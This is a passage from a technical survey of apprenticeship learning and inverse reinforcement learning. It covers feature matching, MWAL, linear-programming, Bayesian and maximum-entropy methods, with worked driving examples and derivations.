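rounds. While the distance to $\mu_E$ is more than $\epsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k/(k+(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)}$. This factor can be very close to 1. With 64 features, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, which is 1% of the largest possible return, the bound comes to about 8.6 million rounds. Abbeel and Ng used 30 in their driving experiment, so the bound is mainly a proof that the algorithm stops.

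The learner also has to estimate $\mu_E$ from recordings. To come within $\epsilon$ of the expert with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories. The number of states does not appear in either bound, because the learner estimates only $k$ averages. With only ten trips, luck still matters. If both shortcuts had ended in the ditch, the learner would have taken the safe road on only 60% of trips.

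*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) explains why the projection version converges slowly by showing that it is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 algorithm for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the function is the squared distance to $\mu_E$, and the set contains the feature expectations of all policies and mixtures. The paper's modified algorithm can also reduce the weight of earlier policies that no longer help. The number of rounds then grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, and the modified algorithm also did better in the paper's experiments. The max-margin version reoptimises the weights of all its policies in every round, and *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) identifies it with another fast variant of Frank–Wolfe.

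Each round still contains a full planning problem. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that if the learner has to solve this problem by trial and error, the number of interactions it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. They reduce this growth to polynomial by starting the learner's practice runs in states that the expert visited, although small errors may then build up over a long task.

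### A gridworld and five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng tested both versions on a 128×128 grid where each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, with one feature for each, and gave rewards to only a few regions. When the learner knew the expert's feature expectations exactly, the two versions converged at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster.

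They then estimated the feature expectations from recorded trajectories and compared apprenticeship learning with three ways of copying the expert. One repeated the expert's action in any state the expert had visited and acted randomly elsewhere. The other two used a single rule throughout each region. One of these always took the expert's most common action there, and the other chose actions at random with the same frequencies as the expert. Apprenticeship learning approached the expert's return with only a few trajectories, far fewer than the alternatives. The methods with one rule per region never did as well, because their rules were too simple to express the expert's policy.

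This comparison favours apprenticeship learning in two ways. Its planner used the exact transition probabilities, while the copying methods did not. Its score was the return of the best policy in its collection, and picking that policy requires knowing the true reward.

In the second experiment, a simulated car drove at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. It could use three lanes or leave the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One researcher demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. For each style, the researchers ran the algorithm and chose a policy by inspection.

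The learned policies resembled the teacher's driving in all five styles. The nasty teacher was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%. Their lane choices matched less closely, with the teacher spending 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy 32%. No true reward existed, so Abbeel and Ng could not measure how much such differences mattered.

The weights behind the chosen policies mostly made sense. For the nice style, they penalised collisions and favoured the right lane. But for a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, they gave collisions a small positive reward. This is consistent with the theory, because its guarantee does not cover the weights.

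### Doing better than the expert

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) wanted a learner that would not copy a bad expert's faults. Their method uses knowledge of whether each feature is good or bad, which demonstrations do not supply. In the shortcut example, an engineer might be sure that drivers like the goal and dislike the ditch without knowing how much. If the ditch feature equals −1 instead of 1, both weights must be positive or zero. They also scale the weights to add up to 1.

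They treat the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks a policy or mixture $\psi$, and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert:

$$v^*=\max_\psi\min_w\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

The value $v^*$ cannot be negative, because the learner can always match the expert. If $v^*$ is positive, the learner can beat the expert under every allowed reward.

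In the example, a learner that takes the safe road on every trip raises goal arrivals from 0.9 to 1 and cuts ditch arrivals from 0.1 to 0. It gains 0.1 on each feature, so it beats the driver by 0.1 whatever the weights are.

The opponent's options are a list of features, but the learner has one option for every possible policy, which is far too many to write down. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), therefore plays the game repeatedly. It starts with equal weights. In round $t$ it finds the best policy $\pi_t$ for the current weights, and then updates each weight by

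$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;w_i\,\beta^{\,(1-\gamma)(\mu_i(\pi_t)-\mu_{E,i})/4},$$

where $\beta$ is slightly less than 1, before rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Features on which the policy falls behind the expert gain weight, so later policies pay more attention to them. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture that gives each of its policies the same probability.

In each round, the learner plans after seeing the weights, so it beats the expert by at least $v^*$ under those weights. The update rule produces weights that are, on average, nearly as bad for the learner as the worst fixed weights would have been. The mixture's margin over the expert must therefore be close to $v^*$ even under the worst weights.

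MWAL's bound on the number of rounds grows with $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of features, compared with $k\log k$ for Abbeel and Ng's bound. Going from 64 features to 6,400 roughly doubles the MWAL bound and multiplies Abbeel and Ng's by more than 100. But Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues note that methods of this kind cannot improve on $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds, so MWAL suits problems with many features better than problems that need great precision. Syed and Schapire's analysis also lowers the number of demonstrations needed, but they believe the same analysis applies to the projection algorithm.

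They compared the two algorithms in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. A fast expert who did not care about collisions had 1.1 collisions per second, and so did the projection learner. MWAL drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection learner copied this behaviour, while MWAL drove at medium speed and did neither.

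MWAL got the same results when it had no expert and looked for the best policy under the worst weights. Its improvement over the second expert therefore came from the signs of the features, and the demonstrations had no visible effect. This helps if the expert is incompetent, but if the expert wants to hit cars, as in Abbeel and Ng's nasty style, MWAL cannot learn that behavior.

An engineer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, so the learner goes back to matching the expert, which in the shortcut example means the 80/20 split. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) takes the idea of using partial knowledge of the reward to outperform a demonstrator and extends it to environments described by causal diagrams.

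### One linear program, one policy

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, solve the same game without repeated planning. They search over occupancy measures instead of policies. If $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, their program is

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{B,\rho}\;\;& B\\ \text{subject to}\;\;& B\le\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\phi_i(s,a)-\mu_{E,i}&&\text{for every feature } i,\\ &\sum_a\rho(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s|s',a')\,\rho(s',a')&&\text{for every state } s,\\ &\rho(s,a)\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

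The first constraint makes $B$ the learner's smallest advantage on any feature. The second requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Any $\rho$ that meets these flow conditions is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, which uses the same action probabilities whenever it reaches a given state. The learner recovers that policy by dividing:

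$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

In the shortcut example, a learner that takes the safe road with probability $x$ has an advantage of $0.5x-0.4$ on both features. The program therefore sets $x=1$ and $B=0.1$, the same answer as before.

We can also use the flow conditions to turn any mixture of policies, including those from MWAL and Abbeel and Ng's algorithms, into a single stationary policy. The conditions are linear, so a weighted average of the policies' occupancy measures satisfies them too, and the same division gives a stationary policy with the mixture's feature expectations and return.

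The difference can matter on individual trips. A taxi driver might pass the same junction ten times a day and turn left about half the time, with both turns leading back to the junction equally fast. A mixture could turn left every time on half the days and right every time on the others. Its averages would match the driver's, but none of its days would look like the driver's. The stationary policy turns left with probability one half at every pass, so its days look much more like the driver's.

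Converting the mixture to a stationary policy doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a driver joins a motorway and changes lanes often, spending half of each trip in each of two lanes. A mixture that picks a lane at the start and stays in it can match the driver's time in each lane on average, but its stationary version never changes lanes either. If the features record only lane position, nothing in the algorithm favours lane changes. The maximum entropy method adds a rule for choosing among policies that match the expert equally well.

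Syed and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 95% of the expert's return. On a 256×256 grid with 64 features, the linear program took 589 seconds and the fastest version of MWAL took 1,470. On a 48×48 grid with 2,304 features, they took 11 and 1,128 seconds, respectively.

The linear program did worse with imperfect experts, however. In a driving simulator, Syed and colleagues created three experts, each of which was optimal for one feature and mediocre on the others. They then drew the true weights at random and averaged the returns:

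| Expert's speciality | Expert | Linear program | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

No policy can beat an expert on a feature for which the expert is already optimal, so the best possible $B$ is zero. Every policy that is at least as good as the expert on all three features is then a solution, even if another is far better on two of them. MWAL has the same theoretical guarantee but found better policies among these tied solutions, and Syed and colleagues suspected that it might have a stronger guarantee.

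### Missing features and unreachable behaviour

All these guarantees assume that the features cover what the expert cares about. If the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by at most $\epsilon_R$ in every state, the learner may lose up to $2\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ more. This extra loss is small when the features miss only minor details, but an important omission can make the guarantee useless.

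*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The expert goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the two best cells. The learner's only feature indicates whether it is in the middle cell, so a policy that moves back and forth between the two worst cells matches the expert perfectly on this feature while collecting the lowest rewards. More demonstrations of the expert's policy would not help, but a demonstration of a worse policy might. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner's worst possible match is much less harmful.

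Missing features are a particular danger for a learner that tries to beat the expert. Suppose the driver sometimes takes the shortcut for its scenery, which is worth $c$ per trip and is not among the features. Always taking the safe road gains $0.1(g-b)$ from better arrivals and loses $0.2c$ in scenery. If $c$ is more than $(g-b)/2$, the supposedly better policy leaves the driver worse off. The 80/20 mixture keeps the scenery on two trips in ten, even though the learner has no feature for it.

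One remedy is to learn the features along with the policy, as *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) does. It also adjusts the policy towards the expert's expected features without an explicit reward.

Feature matching can also fail when the learner cannot do what the expert does. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano imagines a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star that the learner cannot reach. The star still reliably distinguishes the human from the learner, so the algorithm may keep rewarding attempts to get it. The learner could end up with very few points even if it could have matched the human's score. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) keeps Syed and Schapire's game but drops the assumption that the learner can reproduce the expert's policy.

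## How can a reward be inferred from an expert who makes mistakes?

The driver in the shortcut example took the shortcut on two trips in ten. Maximum margin planning treats those trips as exceptions, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copies them. A model of how experts make mistakes can instead use those trips to estimate how much worse the driver thinks the shortcut is.

### The softmax expert

The usual model is a softmax expert with hard Q-values. Under a reward $R$, this expert picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

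$$P(a|s,R)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a';R)}}.$$

The confidence parameter $\alpha$ sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. At $\alpha=0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\alpha$ grows the expert gets closer to always choosing an optimal action. Many papers write $\beta$ for $\alpha$, or use its inverse, the temperature.

In the shortcut example, the safe road is better by $(g-b)/2$, so the driver takes it with probability

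$$P(\text{safe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(g-b)/2}}.$$

Let $\alpha=1$. The likelihood of the ten trips is highest when the model's odds match the observed odds of four to one. This requires $(g-b)/2=\ln 4$, so $g-b=2\ln4\approx2.77$. The standard error is about $2/\sqrt{n\times0.8\times0.2}$ for $n$ trips, which is 1.6 for ten. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 5.9, so ten trips do not quite rule out an indifferent driver. With 80 safe trips in 100, the estimate is the same but the standard error falls to 0.5.

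The estimate also predicts what the driver would do if the shortcut were repaired to reach the goal 90% of the time. The advantage of the safe road would fall to $0.1\times2.77\approx0.28$, and the driver would take the safe road on 57% of trips.

If all ten trips had been safe, the likelihood would keep rising as $g-b$ grew, so there would be no finite estimate. A learner needs a prior or a bound when the expert makes no mistakes.

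Hard Q-values imply an expert who may err now but evaluates each action as if all later choices will be perfect. This makes no difference in the shortcut example, which has only one choice, but it can matter in longer tasks. Soft Q-values allow for later mistakes. The model also compares actions only within each state, so two routes with the same total reward can get different probabilities, an effect known as label bias.

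### Careful drivers with mild preferences

Doubling every reward doubles every hard Q-value, so halving $\alpha$ at the same time leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Behaviour in a fixed environment therefore cannot separate $\alpha$ from the scale of the reward, however much of it is observed. The ten trips determine only the product $\alpha(g-b)\approx2.77$. A careful driver with $\alpha=2$ and $g-b=1.39$ behaves exactly like a careless one with $\alpha=0.01$ and $g-b=277$.

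The prediction for the repaired shortcut depends only on the product, so this ambiguity does not affect it. The ambiguity matters once a reward of known size is added. Suppose a toll lowers the safe road's reward by 1. With $\alpha=1$, the road's advantage drops from 1.39 to 0.39, and the driver still takes it on 60% of trips. With $\alpha=2$, its advantage drops from 0.69 to −0.31, and the share falls to 35%. Observing the driver after the toll would therefore reveal $\alpha$. Without such an observation, most researchers choose a value.

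### From a prior to a posterior

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir combined the softmax expert with a prior $P(R)$, which describes how plausible each reward is before any observations. They assume that the expert's policy doesn't change over time, so each choice is independent of the others once the reward is known. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

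$$P(R\,|\,\text{data})\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_i P(a_i|s_i,R).$$

The prior determines which reward is preferred when several explain the expert's behavior equally well. A uniform prior treats all rewards within a range as equally likely. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits problems in which most states have little reward. A beta distribution with peaks at both ends suits planning tasks with a few valuable goals.

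With little data, the prior has a large influence. If $g$ and $b$ have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable value of $g-b$ after ten trips is 1.36, about half the maximum likelihood estimate. After 100 trips it is 2.48. The prior also sets the scale of the reward by assumption, since its standard deviation of 1 only has meaning relative to the chosen $\alpha$.

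Ramachandran and Amir treat the softmax denominator as a constant in their posterior formula, although it depends on the reward. For the ten trips, the numerator alone is $e^{\alpha(9g+b)}$, which increases with both $g$ and $b$. Under a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the most probable reward would then be $g=b=1$, and the driver would seem indifferent. Choi and Kim avoid this problem in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) by writing out the full denominator.

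### Walking through the rewards

The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that wander through the possible answers and spend more time at the more probable ones. PolicyWalk moves on a grid of reward vectors with spacing $\delta$:

1. Start at a random reward and compute its optimal policy.
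2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the new reward.
4. If another action now beats the policy's choice in any state, update the policy until it is optimal again.
5. Move to the new reward with probability $\min(1,\,P_{\text{new}}/P_{\text{old}})$, where the two terms are posterior densities. Otherwise stay put.
6. Return to step 2, and finally average the rewards visited.

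Suppose the walk is at $g=1$, $b=-1$ and the next candidate changes $b$ to $-0.5$. With $\alpha=1$, the ten trips are 0.79 times as likely under the new reward as under the current one. The prior is uniform, so the algorithm moves to the new reward with probability 0.79.

Every candidate reward needs its own hard Q-values, so planning has to run inside the loop. PolicyWalk saves work by starting from the previous policy. While that policy remains optimal, its values are linear in the rewards and easy to update. When the optimal policy changes, a few rounds of policy iteration are usually enough, but according to Rawat and Rust, evaluating one policy takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations, or a billion for 1,000 states.

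Ramachandran and Amir prove that under a uniform prior the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of states, $N$. The proof requires rewards no larger than the order of $1/N$. With $\alpha$ fixed, rewards this small make the expert act almost at random when $N$ is large, though Ramachandran and Amir consider the restriction harmless because the learner can rescale the answer afterwards. To keep the expert equally reliable, $\alpha$ would have to grow with $N$, and the bound would then grow exponentially.

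### Acting on the average reward

A learner with thousands of plausible rewards still has to choose one policy. For any fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so the policy's average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir conclude that the learner should plan for the posterior mean, which minimises the expected loss of value. In the shortcut example, the learner always takes the safe road if the mean of $g$ exceeds the mean of $b$, rather than reproducing the driver's mistakes.

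On random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's method and lost less value. One simulated expert was a reinforcement learner that stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither followed the softmax formula, so the result suggests that the method can work even when the expert departs somewhat from its model.

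In a second test, an agent explored dungeons for treasure, and the researchers could put useful knowledge about the rewards into the prior. Their prior, under which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, did significantly better than uniform and Gaussian priors.

### Is the margin method a special case?

Ramachandran and Amir also state, without proof, that Ng and Russell's linear program returns the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, the most probable one, under a Laplacian prior. They assume that the expert is optimal and that the learner knows the expert's whole policy.

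The logarithm of a Laplacian prior is a constant minus a multiple of $\sum_s|R(s)|$, which is Ng and Russell's L1 penalty. A full correspondence would also require the log-likelihood to equal the total margin, but for a softmax expert it does not. For a driver who always takes the safe road, the log-likelihood of the choice is $-\ln(1+e^{-\alpha(g-b)/2})$, which flattens out as the margin grows, while Ng and Russell's objective increases linearly. With $\alpha=1$, a penalty weight of 0.2 and rewards between −1 and 1, the linear program gives $g-b=2$ and the MAP reward has $g-b\approx0.81$.

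Choi and Kim loosen the claim by replacing the likelihood with $e^{\beta f}$, where $f$ can be any score for how well a reward fits the data. Maximum margin planning without its loss function then corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and MWAL, the game-based method of Syed and Schapire, corresponds to a uniform one. Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories also has a uniform prior instead of a Laplacian one. This makes objectives easier to compare, but the spread of the resulting "posterior" is a poor measure of how uncertain the learner should be, because an arbitrary score doesn't model how experts choose.

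### Following a gradient to one reward

A learner that needs only one reward can skip the sampling and improve a first guess by gradient steps. To do so, it must know how the hard Q-values change with the reward weights, even though a planner computes them. Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, showed that for a reward $w\cdot\phi$ the derivative satisfies

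$$\nabla_w Q^*(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\nabla_w Q^*(s',\pi^*(s')).$$

This is the equation for the value of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ with the features in place of the reward. The derivative therefore equals the feature expectations of taking $a$ and then acting optimally. It exists almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the optimal policy unchanged. At weights where the policy switches, the Q-values can have a kink.

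In the shortcut example, the derivatives with respect to $(g,b)$ are (1, 0) for the safe road and (0.5, 0.5) for the shortcut. The gradient of the log-likelihood for the ten trips is

$$\alpha\,\big(8-10\,P(\text{safe})\big)\,(0.5,\,-0.5).$$

If the rewards start at zero and $\alpha=1$, the initial gradient is (1.5, −1.5), so the first step raises $g$ and lowers $b$. The gradient is zero when the model takes the safe road on 80% of trips.

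Neu and Szepesvári's objective, policy matching, is the squared difference between the model's action probabilities and the expert's observed frequencies, with more weight on states that the expert visited often. Here it has the same solution as the average log-likelihood, but its slope can be much smaller. If a learner starts with $g-b=-20$, the model almost never takes the safe road, and the slope with respect to the advantage $(g-b)/2$ is about 0.00015 for the squared error and 0.8 for the average log-likelihood. Policy matching can therefore stall far from the solution. Neu and Szepesvári's remedy is the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights. Its path also does not depend on the units of the features, and in their grid tests it worked well with rescaled features that hurt Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm.

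Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, maximise the likelihood directly. To remove the kinks, they replace the maximum in the equation for $Q^*$ with an average of the next Q-values, weighted by the softmax probabilities. Their Q-values therefore describe an expert who keeps making mistakes, and differ from both the Q-values computed with a maximum and those computed with log-sum-exp. The learner updates the values and their derivatives together in each sweep of the planner. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, spells out these updates and notes that gradient ascent can be very slow. Vroman also notes that nobody had shown that the sweeps converge over an infinite horizon, so the algorithm runs a fixed number of them.

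In one example, a single path across a 5×5 grid reaches the goal and misses several puddles. It is one of many shortest paths, so the expert may have missed the puddles by chance. The maximum likelihood reward still penalises puddles, because this makes the observed path more probable. A single estimate does not show how weak this evidence is.

The two objectives are closely related. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) point out in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both compare the model's choices with the expert's frequencies, one through a logarithm and the other through a square. They also tested a derivative that holds the optimal policy fixed and found it much faster, with almost no loss of quality. This is expected, since away from the kinks it solves the same equation as Neu and Szepesvári's derivative.

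### Several peaks

Choi and Kim use the gradient to find the MAP reward. They store each optimal policy with Ng and Russell's inequalities for it. If a new reward satisfies a stored set of inequalities, the learner can reuse the corresponding policy without planning again, which made their method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

They also prove that hard Q-values are convex in the reward. The log-likelihood is one convex function minus another, so it may have several peaks. With only one choice, as in the shortcut example, the Q-values are linear and the log-likelihood has a single peak.

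Suppose instead that the safe road ends at a fork, with villages worth $x$ and $y$, and that the shortcut is worth zero. The safe road is then worth $\max(x,y)$. Because the recordings stop before the fork, the ten trips are evidence only that one of the villages is attractive. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the posterior has two peaks, one where only $x$ is positive and one where only $y$ is. A gradient method climbs to the peak nearer its starting point, while the posterior mean gives both villages the same reward.

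For this reason Ramachandran and Amir consider the posterior mean more representative. Choi and Kim prefer the MAP reward, and give an example with five states arranged in a line. One action usually moves right, the other always returns to the left end, and the best policy is to keep moving right towards a large reward. Even with priors centred on the true rewards, the posterior mean makes it optimal to stay at the left end, while the MAP reward gives the correct policy.

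The two positions are compatible because the mean is best on average over all the rewards in the posterior but can fail for one particular true reward. Choi and Kim's expert also made no mistakes, whereas the softmax model allowed for errors in some of the moves.

### What a full posterior is worth

Sampling takes a lot of computation, especially when new demonstrations keep arriving. In its experiments, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restarted the sampler after every new demonstration and ran it for 300 steps each time.

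Recent methods avoid the inner loop by working backwards. Computing Q-values from a reward requires planning, but computing a reward from Q-values takes one line:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

ValueWalk, from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), samples Q-values and converts them into rewards. It scales better than PolicyWalk but still relies on sampling. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network to output an approximate posterior over Q-values, including how they vary together.

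On 100 random 8×8 grids, the network's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states. The intervals from AVRIL, an earlier fast method that keeps only one estimate of the Q-values, contained it in 52%. The new method also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, which no Bayesian IRL method had done before, and scored close to a strong method that has no posterior.

A learner that maximises expected return needs only the posterior mean. A cautious learner can use the rest of the posterior to maximise its average return over the worst 10% of plausible rewards. In the grid tests, this raised ValueWalk's worst-case score only from 59.9 to 62.1, a difference smaller than the standard errors.

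The posterior seems more valuable for choosing what to ask the expert next. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) simulate the demonstrations the expert might give from each starting state and choose the state with the greatest expected information gain. In the shortcut example, a demonstration from the middle state would reveal nothing about the reward because the driver has no choice there.

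An earlier rule requests demonstrations from states where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. It failed completely on a grid with a "jail" cell that no action could leave. All actions there were equally good, so the expert's choices stayed unpredictable and the learner kept requesting demonstrations from that cell. With the information-gain rules, the learner found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

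Bajgar, Gould and colleagues also bound the number of queries needed for the learner's return to be within $\epsilon$ of the best possible with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 100 states, four actions, $\alpha=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, their bound exceeds a trillion. On a 100-state grid, a version of their method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the 0.1 standard after about 50 queries.

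These methods fix $\alpha$ in advance. If the chosen value is twice the true one, the inferred difference $g-b$ will be about half its true size when data are plentiful, and more demonstrations will only narrow the posterior around the wrong value.

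## How does the maximum entropy method assign probabilities to whole paths?

A softmax expert with hard Q-values chooses one action at a time, whereas the model Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 assigns a probability to each complete path. They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's feature expectations. Many distributions over paths meet this requirement, and they chose the one with the highest entropy.

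### The least committed distribution

The entropy of a distribution over paths is $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a path. It is zero when one path is certain and highest when all paths are equally likely. Under the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957, one chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on all but one trip and driving in circles on that one. The maximum entropy distribution spreads the interstate miles and bridges over many trips.

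Gleave and Toyer mention a more formal justification for maximizing entropy. Suppose a forecaster announces probabilities, and an adversary then picks the true distribution from those that fit the data. The forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. Announcing the maximum entropy distribution keeps the worst expected penalty as low as possible.

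The shortcut has a random outcome, so it is easier to start with a map where each action always has the same result. A driver can get from home to work by three routes, one of which crosses a bridge. The other two share a road out of town and then split, passing north or south of a park. The only feature is the number of bridge crossings, and the driver takes the bridge on two trips in ten.

Any distribution that gives the bridge route a probability of 0.2 matches this feature. Putting the remaining 0.8 entirely on the north route gives an entropy of 0.50. Splitting it equally between the north and south routes raises the entropy to 1.05, the highest possible under this constraint. The method therefore assigns 0.4 to each, favouring neither side of the park because the feature does not distinguish between them.

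### From the constraint to the formula

Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the total of each feature along a path. The problem is to maximise the entropy subject to

$$\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)=\mu_E\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_\tau P(\tau)=1.$$

The standard method is to give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the constraint costs in entropy. If $w$ holds the multipliers for the features and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the total, setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

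$$-\log P(\tau)-1+w\cdot\phi(\tau)+\lambda=0.$$

The logarithm of each path's probability is therefore $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ plus a constant, so

$$P(\tau|w)=\frac{e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau')}.$$

The normalising constant $Z(w)$ is called the partition function. If we interpret $w$ as reward weights, $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path $e\approx2.72$ times as likely. The derivation did not assume that the driver has a reward. It introduced the weights as multipliers, and treating them as reward weights is an interpretation of the result.

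On the map with three routes, the bridge route has weight $e^w$ and the other two have weight 1. Matching the observed share requires $e^w/(e^w+2)=0.2$, so $w=-\ln2\approx-0.69$.

### Fitting the weights

These weights also make the observed paths as probable as possible. For a fixed start and destination, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

$$\ell(w)=w\cdot\mu_E-\log Z(w),$$

and its gradient is

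$$\nabla\ell(w)=\mu_E-\sum_\tau P(\tau|w)\,\phi(\tau).$$

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's expected feature counts. It is zero when the two match, so maximum likelihood and feature matching have the same solution. In the example, the model with $w=0$ predicts a bridge on a third of trips. The gradient is $0.2-0.33=-0.13$, so the first step lowers $w$ and makes paths with bridges less likely.

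The second derivative of $\log Z$ is the variance of the features under the model, which cannot be negative. With a linear reward, maximising $\ell$ is therefore a convex optimisation problem, and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that the softmax model with hard Q-values lacks this property.

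The solution may still not be unique or finite. A feature with the same total on every path has no effect on the probabilities, so its weight can take any value. If the driver never crosses a bridge, $w$ has no finite estimate, as with a softmax driver who always takes the safe road. One remedy is to require only an approximate match, since a finite sample gives only an estimate of $\mu_E$. Ziebart and colleagues cite a proof that this is equivalent to adding an L1 penalty on the weights, with a heavier penalty for features whose averages are less certain.

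The fitted maximum entropy model has a single set of weights, and its probabilities describe which path the expert will take, although *Principles of Robot Autonomy* introduces the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions. Estimating uncertainty about the weights still requires something like a Bayesian posterior. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same path distribution and gradient as the 2008 paper.

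### Two passes over the map

The gradient requires the model's feature counts, which are averages over all paths. The number of paths soon becomes too large to list, since 20 successive junctions with two exits each already allow about a million. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing paths by working with states instead.

The backward pass computes $Z(s)$, the total weight of all paths from state $s$ to the destination. It sets $Z=1$ at the destination and then works backwards:

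$$Z(s)=\sum_a e^{r(s,a)}\,Z(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The probability of each action is its share of this total:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{r(s,a)}\,Z(s')}{Z(s)}.$$

The forward pass puts a probability of 1 on the starting state and moves it along the roads according to $\pi$. Adding up the probability that passes through each state gives the expected number of visits to that state. Multiplying the visits by the features gives the model's feature counts.

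In the example with $w=-0.69$, the fork at the park has $Z=2$ because two routes of weight 1 leave it. At home, $Z=2+0.5=2.5$, so the driver takes the shared road with probability $2/2.5=0.8$ and the bridge with probability 0.2. The forward pass carries the probability of 0.8 to the fork and splits it equally, giving each route 0.4.

The backward pass is a planning computation. Writing $V(s)=\log Z(s)$ turns it into

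$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{r(s,a)+V(s')}.$$

Ordinary planning without discounting uses the same equation, but with a maximum over actions instead of the log-sum-exp. Each gradient step needs a new backward pass for each destination, so the method still has an inner loop, like Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

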